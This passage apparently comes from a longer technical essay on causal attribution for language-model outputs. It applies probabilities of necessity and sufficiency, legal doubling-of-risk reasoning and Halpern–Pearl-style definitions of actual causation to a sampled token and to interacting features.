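Beckers's own principles seem to imply that the sampler's random number belongs in the causal model. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) asks that a causal model contain only variables that stand for something real, and that it leave out no remaining cause of any variable whose value it explains. Pearl's method adds noise terms until every equation is deterministic. Beckers objects to this when the terms correspond to nothing in the world, but considers it uncontroversial when they correspond to something real. A sampler's random number is a value in a computer's memory that engineers can read,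 record and change. Beckers nevertheless sets pseudo-random generators aside as implementation details, because people who build a probabilistic model intend it to be probabilistic. Setting them aside is reasonable for questions about the model in general, but for a question about a single output, it leaves out one of that output's causes.

### Dawid's doubts about counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has a more basic objection, which Beckers presents as one side of a 25-year debate with Pearl. Suppose an untreated patient did not recover. Pearl's approach assumes that there is a fact about whether this patient would have recovered with the treatment, even if nobody can discover it. Dawid replies that in many cases no real property of the patient determines the answer, and that the counterfactual is then meaningless. To choose a treatment, doctors need only the probability of recovery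 under each option. Dawid and Stephen Senn, quoted by Beckers, add that even in a deterministic universe we would lack the information to predict individual outcomes, so our predictions would still need to be probabilistic.

Beckers also finds a suggestion in Dawid's work for people who want an answer anyway. Once a model includes every real factor, they can treat the outcomes under the two options as independent. In the running example, the chance of "yes" under both options, feature on and feature off, would then be 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Given that "yes" came out with the feature on, the chance of "yes" with it off is 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, the same as in a new draw.

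Beckers also discusses a case from Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil in which independence is convincing. A person playing Russian roulette chooses between a gun with six chambers and a gun with seven, each holding one bullet, and spins and fires only the chosen gun. Because the other gun is never spun, the result with one seems to give no information about what would have happened with the other. A sampler is different if its software would have used the same random number whether the feature was on or off.

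Dawid's objection is therefore weak against a counterfactual that uses the recorded random numbers of the sampler that produced the text. It is much stronger against one that uses Gumbel noise inferred for a text from an inverse-CDF sampler, because those noise values never existed in the machine.

In an intermediate case, the sampler used a random number but nobody kept it. There may be a fact about what the model would have output, but we can only estimate it, and the estimate depends on the sampler. We can't determine which sampler the provider used from the probabilities and the output alone.

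## How likely it is that the representation made the difference

Suppose nobody kept the random number behind the "yes", and the provider's sampler is secret. We still know that the probability of "yes" was 0.6 with the feature on and would have been 0.2 with it off. These two numbers rule out some values for the probability that the feature made the difference, but they do not determine it. Epidemiologists and courts have faced the same problem for decades, because they often know how much an exposure raises the risk of a disease without knowing whether it made a particular patient ill.

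### Necessity and sufficiency

Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, define three quantities. Applied to the running example, they are:

| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Probability of necessity (PN) | The feature was on and "yes" came out. How likely is it that "yes" would not have come out with the feature off? |
| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | The feature was off and "no" came out. How likely is it that "yes" would have come out with the feature on? |
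| Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) | Before we know what happened, how likely is it that the model would output "yes" with the feature on and "no" with it off? |

The probability of necessity is the chance that the but-for claim is true, so it matters most for explaining an output that has already occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a cause would have produced an effect that did not occur. *A framework for causal concept-based model explanations* uses it to assess whether a concept would have been enough to produce a model's output.

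A cause can have a high probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency, or the reverse. In Tian and Pearl's example, a fire needed both a struck match and oxygen, so each has a probability of necessity of 1. But striking a match in a room without a fire will probably start one, since the room almost certainly contains oxygen, while supplying oxygen won't start one unless someone also strikes a match. The match therefore has a much higher probability of sufficiency, which may be why we name it as the cause. Similarly, a feature that represents "this text is in English" might be necessary for almost every English word a model outputs, but sufficient for hardly any particular word.

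### Why two probabilities give only a range

Let x be the probability that the model would output "yes" with the feature on and "no" with it off, which is the PNS. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | "No" with the feature off | "Yes" with the feature off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" with the feature on | x | 0.6 − x | 0.6 |
| "No" with the feature on | 0.8 − x | x − 0.4 | 0.4 |
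| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

An experimenter can measure the table's totals but not its four entries, since no run has the feature both on and off. Probabilities can't be negative, so x must be between 0.4 and 0.6. The output was "yes" with the feature on, which puts us in the top row, so the probability of necessity is x/0.6, which is between 0.67 and 1. The probability of sufficiency is x/0.8, which is between 0.5 and 0.75.

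In general, if p₁ is the probability of the output with the representation and p₀ is its probability without it, then

max(0, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. They credit the bounds to a 1989 paper by the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland on the probability of causation when each individual's risk is a matter of chance.

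In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) derive the range with a table like the one above. In their example, Ann had a headache, took aspirin and recovered. In a large trial on similar people, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without it, so the probability that the aspirin cured Ann is between 0.6 and 1. Dawid has doubts about counterfactuals, but he and his colleagues use them here because they see no current alternative for questions about what caused a known effect.

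Each coupling picks out one point in the range. For the running example:

- A monotone coupling, which never turns a "yes" into a "no" when the probability of "yes" rises, gives 0.67.
- Independent draws give 0.8, because the chance of "no" with the feature off is 0.8 whatever came out before.
- The sampler that sorts the text tokens by probability before each draw gives 1.

The same formula works for a larger vocabulary if we treat every token other than the sampled one as a "no". When the sampler drew B, which had probability 0.2 with the feature on and 0.1 with it off, the probability of necessity was at least 0.5. All the mechanisms we compared for that case gave values from 0.5 to 1.

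### Extra answers and caused answers

Imagine 1,000 runs on the same prompt, and suppose we could see what each run would have produced with the feature off. About 600 runs output "yes" with the feature on, and about 200 would have done so with it off. The feature is therefore responsible for 400 extra "yes" answers. It is tempting to conclude that it caused 400 of the 600, but the number it caused could be anywhere from 400 to 600:

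| Coupling | "Yes" only with the feature on (caused) | "Yes" only with the feature off (prevented) | "Yes" either way | "No" either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 400 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Independent | 480 | 80 | 120 | 320 |
| Sorted before each draw | 600 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The 400 extra "yes" answers are the number the feature caused minus the number it prevented. If it prevented any, it must have caused more than 400. The two probabilities determine only this difference.

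Epidemiologists make a related distinction. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes "excess" cases of a disease, which would not have occurred by a certain date without the exposure, from "etiologic" cases, which the exposure helped cause. In its example, 24 former soldiers develop leukemia within 20 years of exposure to radiation from a nuclear test. Without the radiation, there would have been 18 cases.

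The radiation may have caused mutations that made six soldiers ill and did not affect anyone else, in which case it played a part in six cases. Or it may have made leukemia appear five years sooner in everyone who was going to get it. Six soldiers would then have been healthy at the 20-year mark without the radiation. The other 18 would still have been ill by then, but the radiation made them ill earlier, so it played a part in all 24 cases. The totals are the same under both explanations, and a larger study would not help decide between them.

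In the leukemia example, the gap between 6 and 24 comes from cases that the exposure brought forward, while in the "yes" example the gap comes from answers that the feature prevented. A single draw has no equivalent of getting ill sooner. But in both examples, the difference between two totals isn't enough to tell us how many individuals the cause affected.

### The doubling-of-risk rule

In American civil cases, a plaintiff usually has to show that the injury would more probably than not have been avoided but for the defendant's action. Tian and Pearl describe this standard as a mixture of probability ("more probable than not") and a counterfactual ("but for"). It requires the probability of necessity to be above 0.5.

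Courts have often answered by looking at the relative risk, which is p₁/p₀. When the cause raises the risk, the lower bound on the probability of necessity can be written as

PN ≥ 1 − 1/(relative risk)

so a relative risk above 2 guarantees a probability of necessity above 0.5. According to Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, a federal court applied this rule in *Cook v. United States* (1982), a case about the swine flu vaccine and a nerve disease, Guillain–Barré syndrome. The court reasoned that if vaccination more than doubles the risk, then there is a better than even chance that the vaccine was responsible for a given case among vaccinated people.

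The rule is sound in this direction, as long as nothing else explains the difference in risk. But Dawid and colleagues warn that a relative risk below 2 does not show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. For example, if a disease has a probability of 0.6 with an exposure and 0.4 without it, the relative risk is 1.5, but the probability of necessity could be anything from 0.33 to 1.

Defense lawyers nevertheless argued that plaintiffs must show a doubled risk. Schachtman Law traces their use of this argument to the 1994 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges that seemed to endorse it. Greenland (1999) writes in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that treating (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ as the probability of causation is one of the most common errors expert witnesses make, and that the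 error has entered precedents and legislation. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* likewise argues that proof requires a relative risk above 2 only under restrictive biological assumptions that nobody has shown to hold.

For the feature in the running example, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. A court that accepted the but-for question as meaningful could therefore find, without knowing anything about the sampler, that the feature more likely than not made the difference.

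The rule uses the ratio of probabilities, not odds. Doubling the odds of "yes" from an even chance raises its probability only from 0.5 to 0.67, which guarantees only that the probability of necessity is at least 0.25. The change in logit difference alone is therefore not enough to apply the rule.

### When the representation made the output less likely

If the numbers are swapped, "yes" has a probability of 0.2 with the feature on and 0.6 with it off. Suppose the model still outputs "yes" with the feature on. The lower bound is then 0, because p₁ − p₀ is negative, and the upper bound is 1, because (1 − 0.6)/0.2 is more than 1. We therefore can't infer anything from the two probabilities about whether the feature was necessary for this "yes".

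The probability of necessity can be as low as 0 or as high as 1, depending on how the draws with the feature on and off are coupled. Under a monotone coupling, any draw that gives "yes" with the feature on also gives "yes" with it off, so the model said "yes" despite the feature and the probability is 0. But if the sampler sorts the tokens by probability before each draw, "yes" has the range from 0.8 to 1 with the feature on, and that whole range gives "no" with the feature off, so the probability is 1. The feature made "yes" less likely, but every "yes" produced with the feature on would have been "no" with it off, much like the golf ball that went in only because it hit the tree. If the draws are independent, the probability is 0.4.

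The upper bound is informative only when p₁ and p₀ add up to more than 1. For example, if the feature lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability that the feature was necessary for a "yes" is at most 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17.

### When the range is narrow

Sometimes the coupling hardly matters. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.9 with the representation and 0.01 without it. In 1,000 runs, about 900 would produce the output with the representation and about 10 without it. Even if those 10 all fall among the 900, the other 890 depend on the representation. The probability of necessity is therefore at least 890/900, or about 0.989, under any coupling.

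When a representation raises the probability of the output, the width of the range is the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁, divided by p₁. The range is therefore narrow if the output would have been very unlikely without the representation, or if it was almost certain with it. In the second case, the range can be narrow even if the probability of necessity isn't high. For example, if p₁ is 0.99 and p₀ is 0.5, the probability of necessity is between 0.495 and 0.505.

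The same push to a logit can therefore lead to very different conclusions. Here is what happens when a representation adds 2 to the logit of the text token that came out:

| Probability without the representation | Probability with it | Lowest possible PN | Highest possible PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.9986 | 0.009 | 0.010 |

The representation almost certainly made the difference in the top row, although the output was improbable even with the representation present. It almost certainly didn't in the bottom row, because the model would nearly always have produced the same token without it.

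A representation can be very likely to have made the difference even if it changed the probability of a text token only slightly. Suppose it raises the probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, which is less than one percentage point. If that text token comes out, the probability of necessity is at least 0.99. The probability of sufficiency is only about 0.01, so in a run where both were absent, switching the representation on would rarely have produced the text token. Someone investigating this one output would therefore have good reason to cite the representation as a cause, even though it would be nearly useless for controlling the model.

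The possible range for the probability of necessity is wide when the effect is tiny and the output is fairly probable. For the minor feature that raised the probability of "yes" from 0.599 to 0.6, it could be anything from 0.002 to 0.67.

### If the draw is real chance

The bounds assume a joint distribution over what would happen with the feature on and what would happen with it off, but they don't depend on where that distribution comes from. Tian and Pearl usually treat it as a description of ignorance. A patient's physiology, history and circumstances determine the outcome, and the probabilities reflect what we don't know about them.

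Some epidemiologists instead allow for chance within each individual. In *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*, VanderWeele and Robins (2012) give each person a probability distribution over outcomes for every possible combination of exposures. A 20% risk could then mean that one person in five is certain to fall ill, that everyone has a one in five chance, or something in between. In *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers often can't tell such sources of variation apart and have to assume which ones are present. For a language model, we can tell them apart by running the same prompt many times, which shows how much the output varies when only the random draw changes.

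In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) first show that, unless we make further assumptions, the old bounds still apply even if chance remains after we have fixed every hidden cause. This is because models with real chance can produce exactly the same joint distributions as deterministic ones.

The two kinds of model differ once we add assumptions. If there are no hidden causes, Beckers's rules make the outcomes with and without the cause independent. The probability of necessity is then 1 − p₀, which is 0.8 in the running example, and the probability of sufficiency is p₁, or 0.6. For systems with intrinsic chance, such as those in quantum mechanics, Tian and Pearl let the outcome remain uncertain even when all the background conditions are known. If we leave the sampler's random number out of those conditions, Pearl's approach also gives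 0.8, the probability of "no" with the feature off.

Watson and Beckers also reconsider monotonicity, which in a deterministic model reduces the range to the single value (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. In a model with chance, monotonicity is a demanding assumption because it requires the effect, in every hidden state, to be either certain with the cause or impossible without it. They propose a weaker version, in which the cause does not lower the probability of the effect in any hidden state. Under this version, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁ is the lower end of a range.

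Suppose an outsider knows the figures 0.6 and 0.2 only as averages over conversations with different hidden instructions, and that the feature doesn't lower the probability of "yes" in any conversation. If each draw is truly random, Watson and Beckers's formula gives a probability of necessity between 0.67 and 0.89. It is 0.89 if the model says "yes" exactly when the feature is on in 40% of conversations, while in the other 60% the feature makes no difference and "yes" has a probability of 1/3. Two-thirds of the "yes" answers then come from the first group, where the feature was certainly necessary. The rest come from the second, where a new draw would give "no" two times in three. The total is 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3), or 0.89.

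The second group would contribute nothing if the causal model included the distribution as a variable, since the feature doesn't change the distribution there.

### What is different about a network

The bounds assume no confounding, meaning that whether the cause was present is independent of how the individual would have fared with or without it. Tian and Pearl show how much this assumption matters with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In an experiment, 16 of 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of 1,000 who did not. The two excess deaths are only 0.125 of the deaths among those who received it. But Mr. A chose to take the drug, and among patients free to choose, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users died.

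Non-users who died therefore made up 28 of these 2,000 people, or 1.4%, which equals the death rate in the experiment when nobody took the drug. These non-users account for everyone who would have died without the drug, so nobody who chose to take it would have died without it. The drug certainly killed Mr. A, even though the experiment alone suggested that it was barely dangerous.

This cannot happen with a single draw from a language model when the experimenter has the full prompt. The text so far determines whether the feature is active, and the sampler's random numbers are independent of the text, so knowing that the feature was active gives no information about which random number came up. The experimenter can also compute p₁ and p₀ directly, with one pass through the network for each, instead of estimating them from a sample of patients who may differ from the one in question.

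The range still depends on what replaces the feature. If setting the feature to zero gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 but setting it to its average gives 0.5, the lower bound falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

Averaging over prompts can also mislead. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and chemistry questions:

| | Probability of "yes", feature on | Probability of "yes", feature off | Range for PN |
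|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 to 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 to 1 |

The averages are the same as in the running example, but neither subject has those probabilities. The feature was certainly necessary for every "yes" to a history question, but we can't infer from the probabilities whether it was necessary for a "yes" to a chemistry question. Three-quarters of the "yes" answers with the feature on are about history, so separating the subjects also raises the lower bound for all "yes" answers from 0.67 to 0.75.

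The statisticians David Freedman and Philip Stark argued that statistics about a population may not apply to a particular plaintiff, who has characteristics that the data leave out. Tian and Pearl reply that if we took every relevant detail into account, the probability of necessity would always be 0 or 1, and they doubt that lawmakers meant this by "more probable than not". They think courts should use the most specific information for which there are reliable data.

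We know far more about a single draw from a network than about a patient, for whom countless details are missing and most can't be known. We have the prompt and the exact values of both probabilities, so only the coupling is uncertain. We can't learn the coupling from more runs, but we can get it from the sampler's code if we accept that the counterfactual run would use the same random number. If that number was also recorded, the probability of necessity becomes 0 or 1.

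## When several representations push towards the same output

To estimate how likely it is that a representation made the difference, we compared the output's probability with and without it and left everything else in place. This comparison can mislead if another representation would have done the same job. Suppose two features, F and G, both favor "yes" on a certain prompt, and an experimenter computes the probability of "yes" for every combination:

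| | G on | G off |
|---|---|---|
| F on | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| F off | 0.55 | 0.10 |

Features F and G were both on, and the model output "yes". Switching off either one alone lowers the probability of "yes" by only 0.05, but switching off F when G is already off lowers it by 0.45. A researcher who tests one feature at a time will miss this and conclude that neither matters much.

The logit of "yes" relative to "no" is −2.20 with neither feature on, 0.20 with one and 0.41 with both. Either feature adds 2.40 by itself but only 0.20 when the other is already on. Softmax does not explain this difference, because if each feature always added 2.40, "yes" would have a probability of 0.93 with both on, not 0.60. The features must interact earlier in the network. For example, both might activate the same neuron, which is close to its maximum when one of them is on.

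Philosophers call a case like this overdetermination if each cause is enough for the effect and both operate. In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and a backup would have produced it otherwise. This happens in another version of the Suzy and Billy example, where both throws are accurate and Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first. The but-for test fails in both kinds of case. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, for example, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

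### Halpern and Pearl's definitions

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it with some other variables held fixed. They published one definition in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares both with a third version. Under the 2005 definition, F's being on is an actual cause of "yes" if it passes four tests:

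1. F was on and the model output "yes".
2. We can set some of the other variables to certain values, which need not be their actual ones, so that switching F off changes the output.
3. With F on, the output is still "yes" under those settings. It must remain "yes" if we undo any of the settings, and if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
4. The proposed cause contains nothing unnecessary. If F is enough to pass the other tests, "F was on and the user sneezed" is not a cause.

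Under the 2015 definition, the second test still allows us to hold other variables fixed, but only at their actual values. This makes the third test redundant, because fixing variables at those values changes nothing while F is on.

Both versions give the expected answer about Suzy and Billy, provided the causal model has a variable for whether each rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock did not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw would matter only if we supposed that Suzy did not throw. The 2015 definition rules this out because she did throw. The 2005 definition allows it, but Billy's throw then fails the third test because if we return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives even though Billy throws.

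Supposing things that did not happen when testing for causes can produce strange results. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has decided not to poison it. Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival, because it would have saved them if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the 2015 definition, it is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's restraint. Similarly, a feature that suppresses insults could count as a cause of a polite reply under the 2005 definition even if nothing in the prompt was pushing the model toward an insult.

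These definitions assume a deterministic model, so we can apply them directly to F and G under greedy decoding. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, the model outputs "yes" when at least one feature is on and "no" when both are off. This has the same structure as Halpern's forest fire example, in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down.

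Under the 2005 definition, we can suppose that G was off. F then determines the output, so F is a cause, and so is G by the same argument. Under the 2015 definition, G has to stay on, and switching off F leaves the output at "yes", so neither feature is a cause by itself. Switching both off changes the output, so the pair is a cause and each feature is part of one. Halpern thinks that what we ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in this sense. The 2015 definition has the advantage of distinguishing this case from one in which the fire needs both the lightning and the match, where each is a cause by itself.

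Which features count as causes also depends on what happens between the features and the output. Suppose the network contains a backup neuron that fires only when G is on and F is off, and the model outputs "yes" if either F is on or the backup neuron fires. The four combinations of features still give the same four answers. But the backup neuron was silent, and if we hold it silent and switch off F, the answer becomes "no". F is now a cause under every version of the definition, and G is not part of any cause. Experiments on F and G alone therefore can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, so we have to examine the components in between.

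### Two mob bosses and one murder

*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) adapts the 2001 wording to cases involving chance by replacing "changes the output" with "lowers its probability". In its main example, two mob bosses, Corleone and Barzini, independently order the murder of a police chief.

Corleone's gunman, Sonny, will shoot at the chief with probability 0.9 if ordered to, but his aim is poor, and his shot kills with probability 0.5. Barzini's gunman, Turk, lives farther away and gets a chance only if Sonny does not shoot. In that case, Turk shoots with probability 0.9, and his shot kills with probability 0.9. Both bosses give the order, and Sonny shoots the chief dead before Turk arrives.

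| Who gives an order | Probability that the chief dies |
|---|---|
| Both | (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.531 |
| Only Barzini | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| Only Corleone | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |

Corleone's order lowered the probability of the death from 0.81 to 0.531, because his gunman might botch the attempt and still keep Barzini's better gunman away. Barzini's order raised the probability from 0.45 to 0.531. Yet Corleone's order caused the death and Barzini's did not, so comparing the probability of death with and without each order gives the wrong answer about both.

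Fenton-Glynn's definition has two main requirements. The candidate cause must raise the probability of the effect when some other variables are held fixed, and it must still do so when any of the events between cause and effect are also set to what actually happened. If we hold fixed that Turk did not shoot, Corleone's order raises the probability of death from about 0 to 0.45. Adding the fact that Sonny did shoot makes it 0.5, so the order passes. Barzini's order raises the probability only if we suppose that Sonny did not shoot, in which case it goes from about 0 to 0.81. But Turk did not actually shoot, and once we add that fact, the probability is about 0 even with the order, so Barzini's order fails the second requirement.

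Charles Twardy and Kevin Korb had proposed a similar extension in 2011. They restore only the probabilities that the events in between originally had, whereas Fenton-Glynn sets those events to their actual values. Fenton-Glynn objects that restoring only the probabilities discards information about what actually happened, and uses two variations on the murder to illustrate the problem.

In one case, neither gunman shoots and the chief happens to die of a heart attack, so neither order caused the death. But Twardy and Korb's test for Corleone's order uses Sonny's 0.9 probability of shooting and leaves out the fact that he did not shoot. The order therefore passes the test, just as it did when Sonny killed the chief.

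In the other variation, Sonny does not shoot, but Turk does and kills the chief. Barzini's order was clearly a cause. But before anyone knew what Sonny would do, Turk had only a 0.09 probability of shooting. Restoring that figure lowers the probability of death from 0.81 to 0.081, so the order fails Twardy and Korb's test. They were, however, defining a broader notion of causal relevance and thought that actual causation would also require an account of causal processes. Fenton-Glynn replies that these cases are counterexamples to the broader notion too.

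When the output is sampled, Fenton-Glynn's definition counts F and G each as a cause of the "yes". F raises the probability of "yes" from 0.55 to 0.60 with G on, and from 0.10 to 0.55 with G off. The pair is also a cause, because a smaller set of events rules out a larger one as a cause only if it makes the same difference to the probabilities, and switching off both features makes a much larger difference than switching off one.

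The requirement about events in between matters mostly when a chancy process stops partway, as when Sonny fails to shoot. A language model has no such process, because its only chancy step is the draw itself. F and G are therefore causes of every "yes" drawn on this prompt, whatever the random number was.

### Simplifying the model, or averaging over it

Two recent proposals change the question instead of the list of permitted settings. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) asks why we should care what would have happened if the backup had been absent, given that it was there. Beckers answers that claims about actual causes help us communicate and learn the structure of a causal model. A model is usually just the simplest one that fits our evidence, so we should also consider models with fewer causal connections.

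Beckers removes a connection by replacing the missing influence with an open possibility. In the bottle example, we can delete the arrow from "Billy's rock hits" to "the bottle shatters". In the simplified model, the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw was an actual cause. In general, an event is an actual cause if, in some suitable simplification, the effect might have been different without that event. A simplification is unsuitable if it removes a dependence that was present in the actual case.

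Suppose a causal model contains only F, G and the output under greedy decoding. If the arrow from G to the output is deleted, the answer is "yes" when F is on and could be either "yes" or "no" when F is off. F is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to G.

The definition considers only whether an output is possible, not how probable it is, so it is very permissive if we treat the sampler as truly random. If we had switched off any one of the features that affect the distribution, the model might have output "no" instead of "yes". The definition would therefore count even a feature that made "yes" less likely as a cause of "yes".

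*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces a yes-or-no verdict on causation with a score called probabilistic causal impact. Halpern's definition requires only one set of variables that reveals the dependence when held fixed, whereas this method averages over many possible sets. In each trial, the method picks some suspected causes to change, some other variables to hold at their actual values, and a value for the noise. It then runs the model twice with that noise, first with the suspected causes at their actual values and then with them changed. The trial counts in favor of each suspected cause that was picked if the outcome occurs in the first run but not the second.

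Their main example is an imaginary bank that checks the credit of 90% of men but only 20% of women, and rejects everyone it does not check. Alice has bad credit and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would probably have checked her credit and rejected her anyway, so changing her gender alone seems to make little difference. When nothing is held fixed, the method scores her credit higher than her gender, at 0.240 against 0.210. When it also includes trials that hold fixed whether she failed a credit check, her gender scores higher, at 0.263 against 0.199.

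We can calculate a score for F in the same way. Assume the sampler uses the same random number in both runs and gives "yes" the lowest part of the range. Changing F alone turns a "yes" into a "no" for 5% of random numbers, and changing both features does so for 50%. If the method is equally likely to pick F, G or both, the score for F is (0.05 + 0.50 + 0)/3, or about 0.18. G has the same score. If the method changed only one feature at a time, both scores would fall to 0.025.

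The analyst must therefore decide how much weight to give each set, and that decision can matter more than any property of the features. Urbaniak and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the analyst makes the choice openly, but they acknowledge that one revealing set can get lost among many uninformative ones, or that the sampling can miss it.

They tested the method in four settings:

- On artificial models with known causes, including overdetermination and preemption, it agreed with the verdicts of actual causation in all ten checks.
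- On models of increasing size, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. The new method was still identifying causes correctly 85% of the time at 89 variables.
- In a simulated epidemic, it assigned lockdowns about twice as much responsibility as masks, where a but-for test could not separate them.
- It also ran on a property-valuation model in commercial use, trained on millions of records.

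None of these was a language model, and 89 variables is very few compared with the number of features in one.

Here is how the definitions compare on the example. The verdicts on G are the same as those on F.

| Definition | F by itself | F and G as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test, greedy decoding | Not a cause | Passes |
| Halpern and Pearl 2005, greedy decoding | Cause | Not a cause, since one feature is enough |
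| Halpern 2015, greedy decoding | Part of a cause | Cause |
| Beckers, greedy decoding | Cause | No separate verdict |
| Fenton-Glynn, sampling | Cause | Cause |
| Probabilistic causal impact, sampling | Score of 0.18 | No separate score, but raises the score of each |

They disagree mostly about whether the word "cause" applies to each feature or to the pair. None of them supports the conclusion, suggested by a one-at-a-time experiment, that F and G had little to do with the answer.

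### What patching studies can miss

Interpretability researchers often test one component at a time. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that promotes the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, the two detectors may have almost the same effect, so removing only one will barely change the output.

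How often this happens is unclear. Mueller notes that networks contain a lot of redundancy, since engineers can remove many parts without much loss in performance. But as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of different components usually add up, so each component has a measurable effect. Even F and G have an effect of 0.05 each. However, researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds a threshold, and with a threshold of 0.1 they would discard both.

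The evidence for preemption is better. Mueller cites research on "backup heads" and the "Hydra effect", in which some components compensate after researchers remove others. Mueller expects researchers using ordinary ablation to find the original component but miss its backup, which has no effect until the original is gone. But if the backup compensates completely, removing the original won't change the output, and researchers will miss both. They can detect the original by removing it while holding the backup at its activation from the undisturbed run, as the 2015 definition holds Billy's miss fixed.

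Backups are also easier to look for, because researchers can remove the components they already know about and see which others start to matter. Overdetermination offers no such starting point, and there are many combinations to search, since 1,000 features form nearly 500,000 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Mueller suggests searching greedily, adding one component at a time, and also switching components on where they are normally off. On a run with F and G both off, switching on either one raises the probability of "yes" from 0.10 to 0.55, an increase that is easy to notice.

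Mueller's other criticism concerns chains of causes, in which A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. On Lewis's theory, in which a chain of dependences is enough for causation, the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Similarly, a feature in a network might activate a second feature that favors "yes" while also triggering something that cancels the second feature's effect. Mueller argues that we should expect such failures of transitivity by default, unless all of A's influence on C passes through B and A can put B into any of its possible states.

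This affects which components researchers find. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They kept the features that affected the model's answer. One was a succession feature in layer 3, which promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in their diagram led to it. Mueller repeated the analysis using the succession feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's answer. Features in the earliest layer detected particular numbers. These fed features for lists of numbers in any order, which in turn fed features for increasing sequences. In a parallel chain, features for commas fed features for commas within lists of numbers.

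The missing features help to explain how the succession feature arises, although the original search did not pick them up as affecting the answer. But including every such local influence would make the diagram unreadable. The new analysis also found features for numbered citations, which may reflect the texts used in the experiment more than how the model counts. A diagram of local influences is not enough to support a claim about a particular output. Even if F affects a second feature and that feature affects the probability of "yes", we still have to switch off F and check whether the probability changes.

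### Competition in the network and chance in the draw

Competition from G and the random draw can each prevent us from saying that F caused a particular "yes".

More interventions can show how F and G jointly affect the output. Four passes through the network give the exact probability of the output for every combination of F and G being present or absent, and further passes with intermediate components held fixed show whether one feature is a backup for the other. With many features, there are too many combinations to test in practice, although the experimenter can still inspect every step of the network's computation.

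Suppose we have done all this and know the four probabilities exactly. The sampler gives "yes" the lowest part of the range, from 0 to 0.60 with both features on, from 0 to 0.55 with one, and from 0 to 0.10 with neither. A "yes" could then have come about in three ways:

| Random number | Share of "yes" answers | What "yes" required | Causes, 2005 definition | Causes, 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
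| 0 to 0.10 | 17% | Neither feature | None | None |
| 0.10 to 0.55 | 75% | At least one feature | F and G separately | The pair |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 8% | Both features | F and G separately | F and G separately |

The network did exactly the same thing in all three cases, so we can't determine which of them occurred by experimenting on its features. The shares also depend on the sampler. If it sorts the text tokens by probability before each draw, "yes" moves to the top of the range when both features are off, and the shares become 0%, 92% and 8%.

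The table treats the random number as part of the background, which the definitions do not allow us to change. If the causal model instead includes it among the variables we may reset, the 2005 definition lets us set it to 0.3 even if it was actually 0.05. F and G would then count as causes of a "yes" that the network would have output without either of them. The 2015 definition avoids this problem because it keeps the number at 0.05.

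## From one text token to a whole answer

Most outputs that people want explained are longer than one text token. Each token the sampler draws becomes part of the input for the next step, so each draw is a cause of every later distribution.

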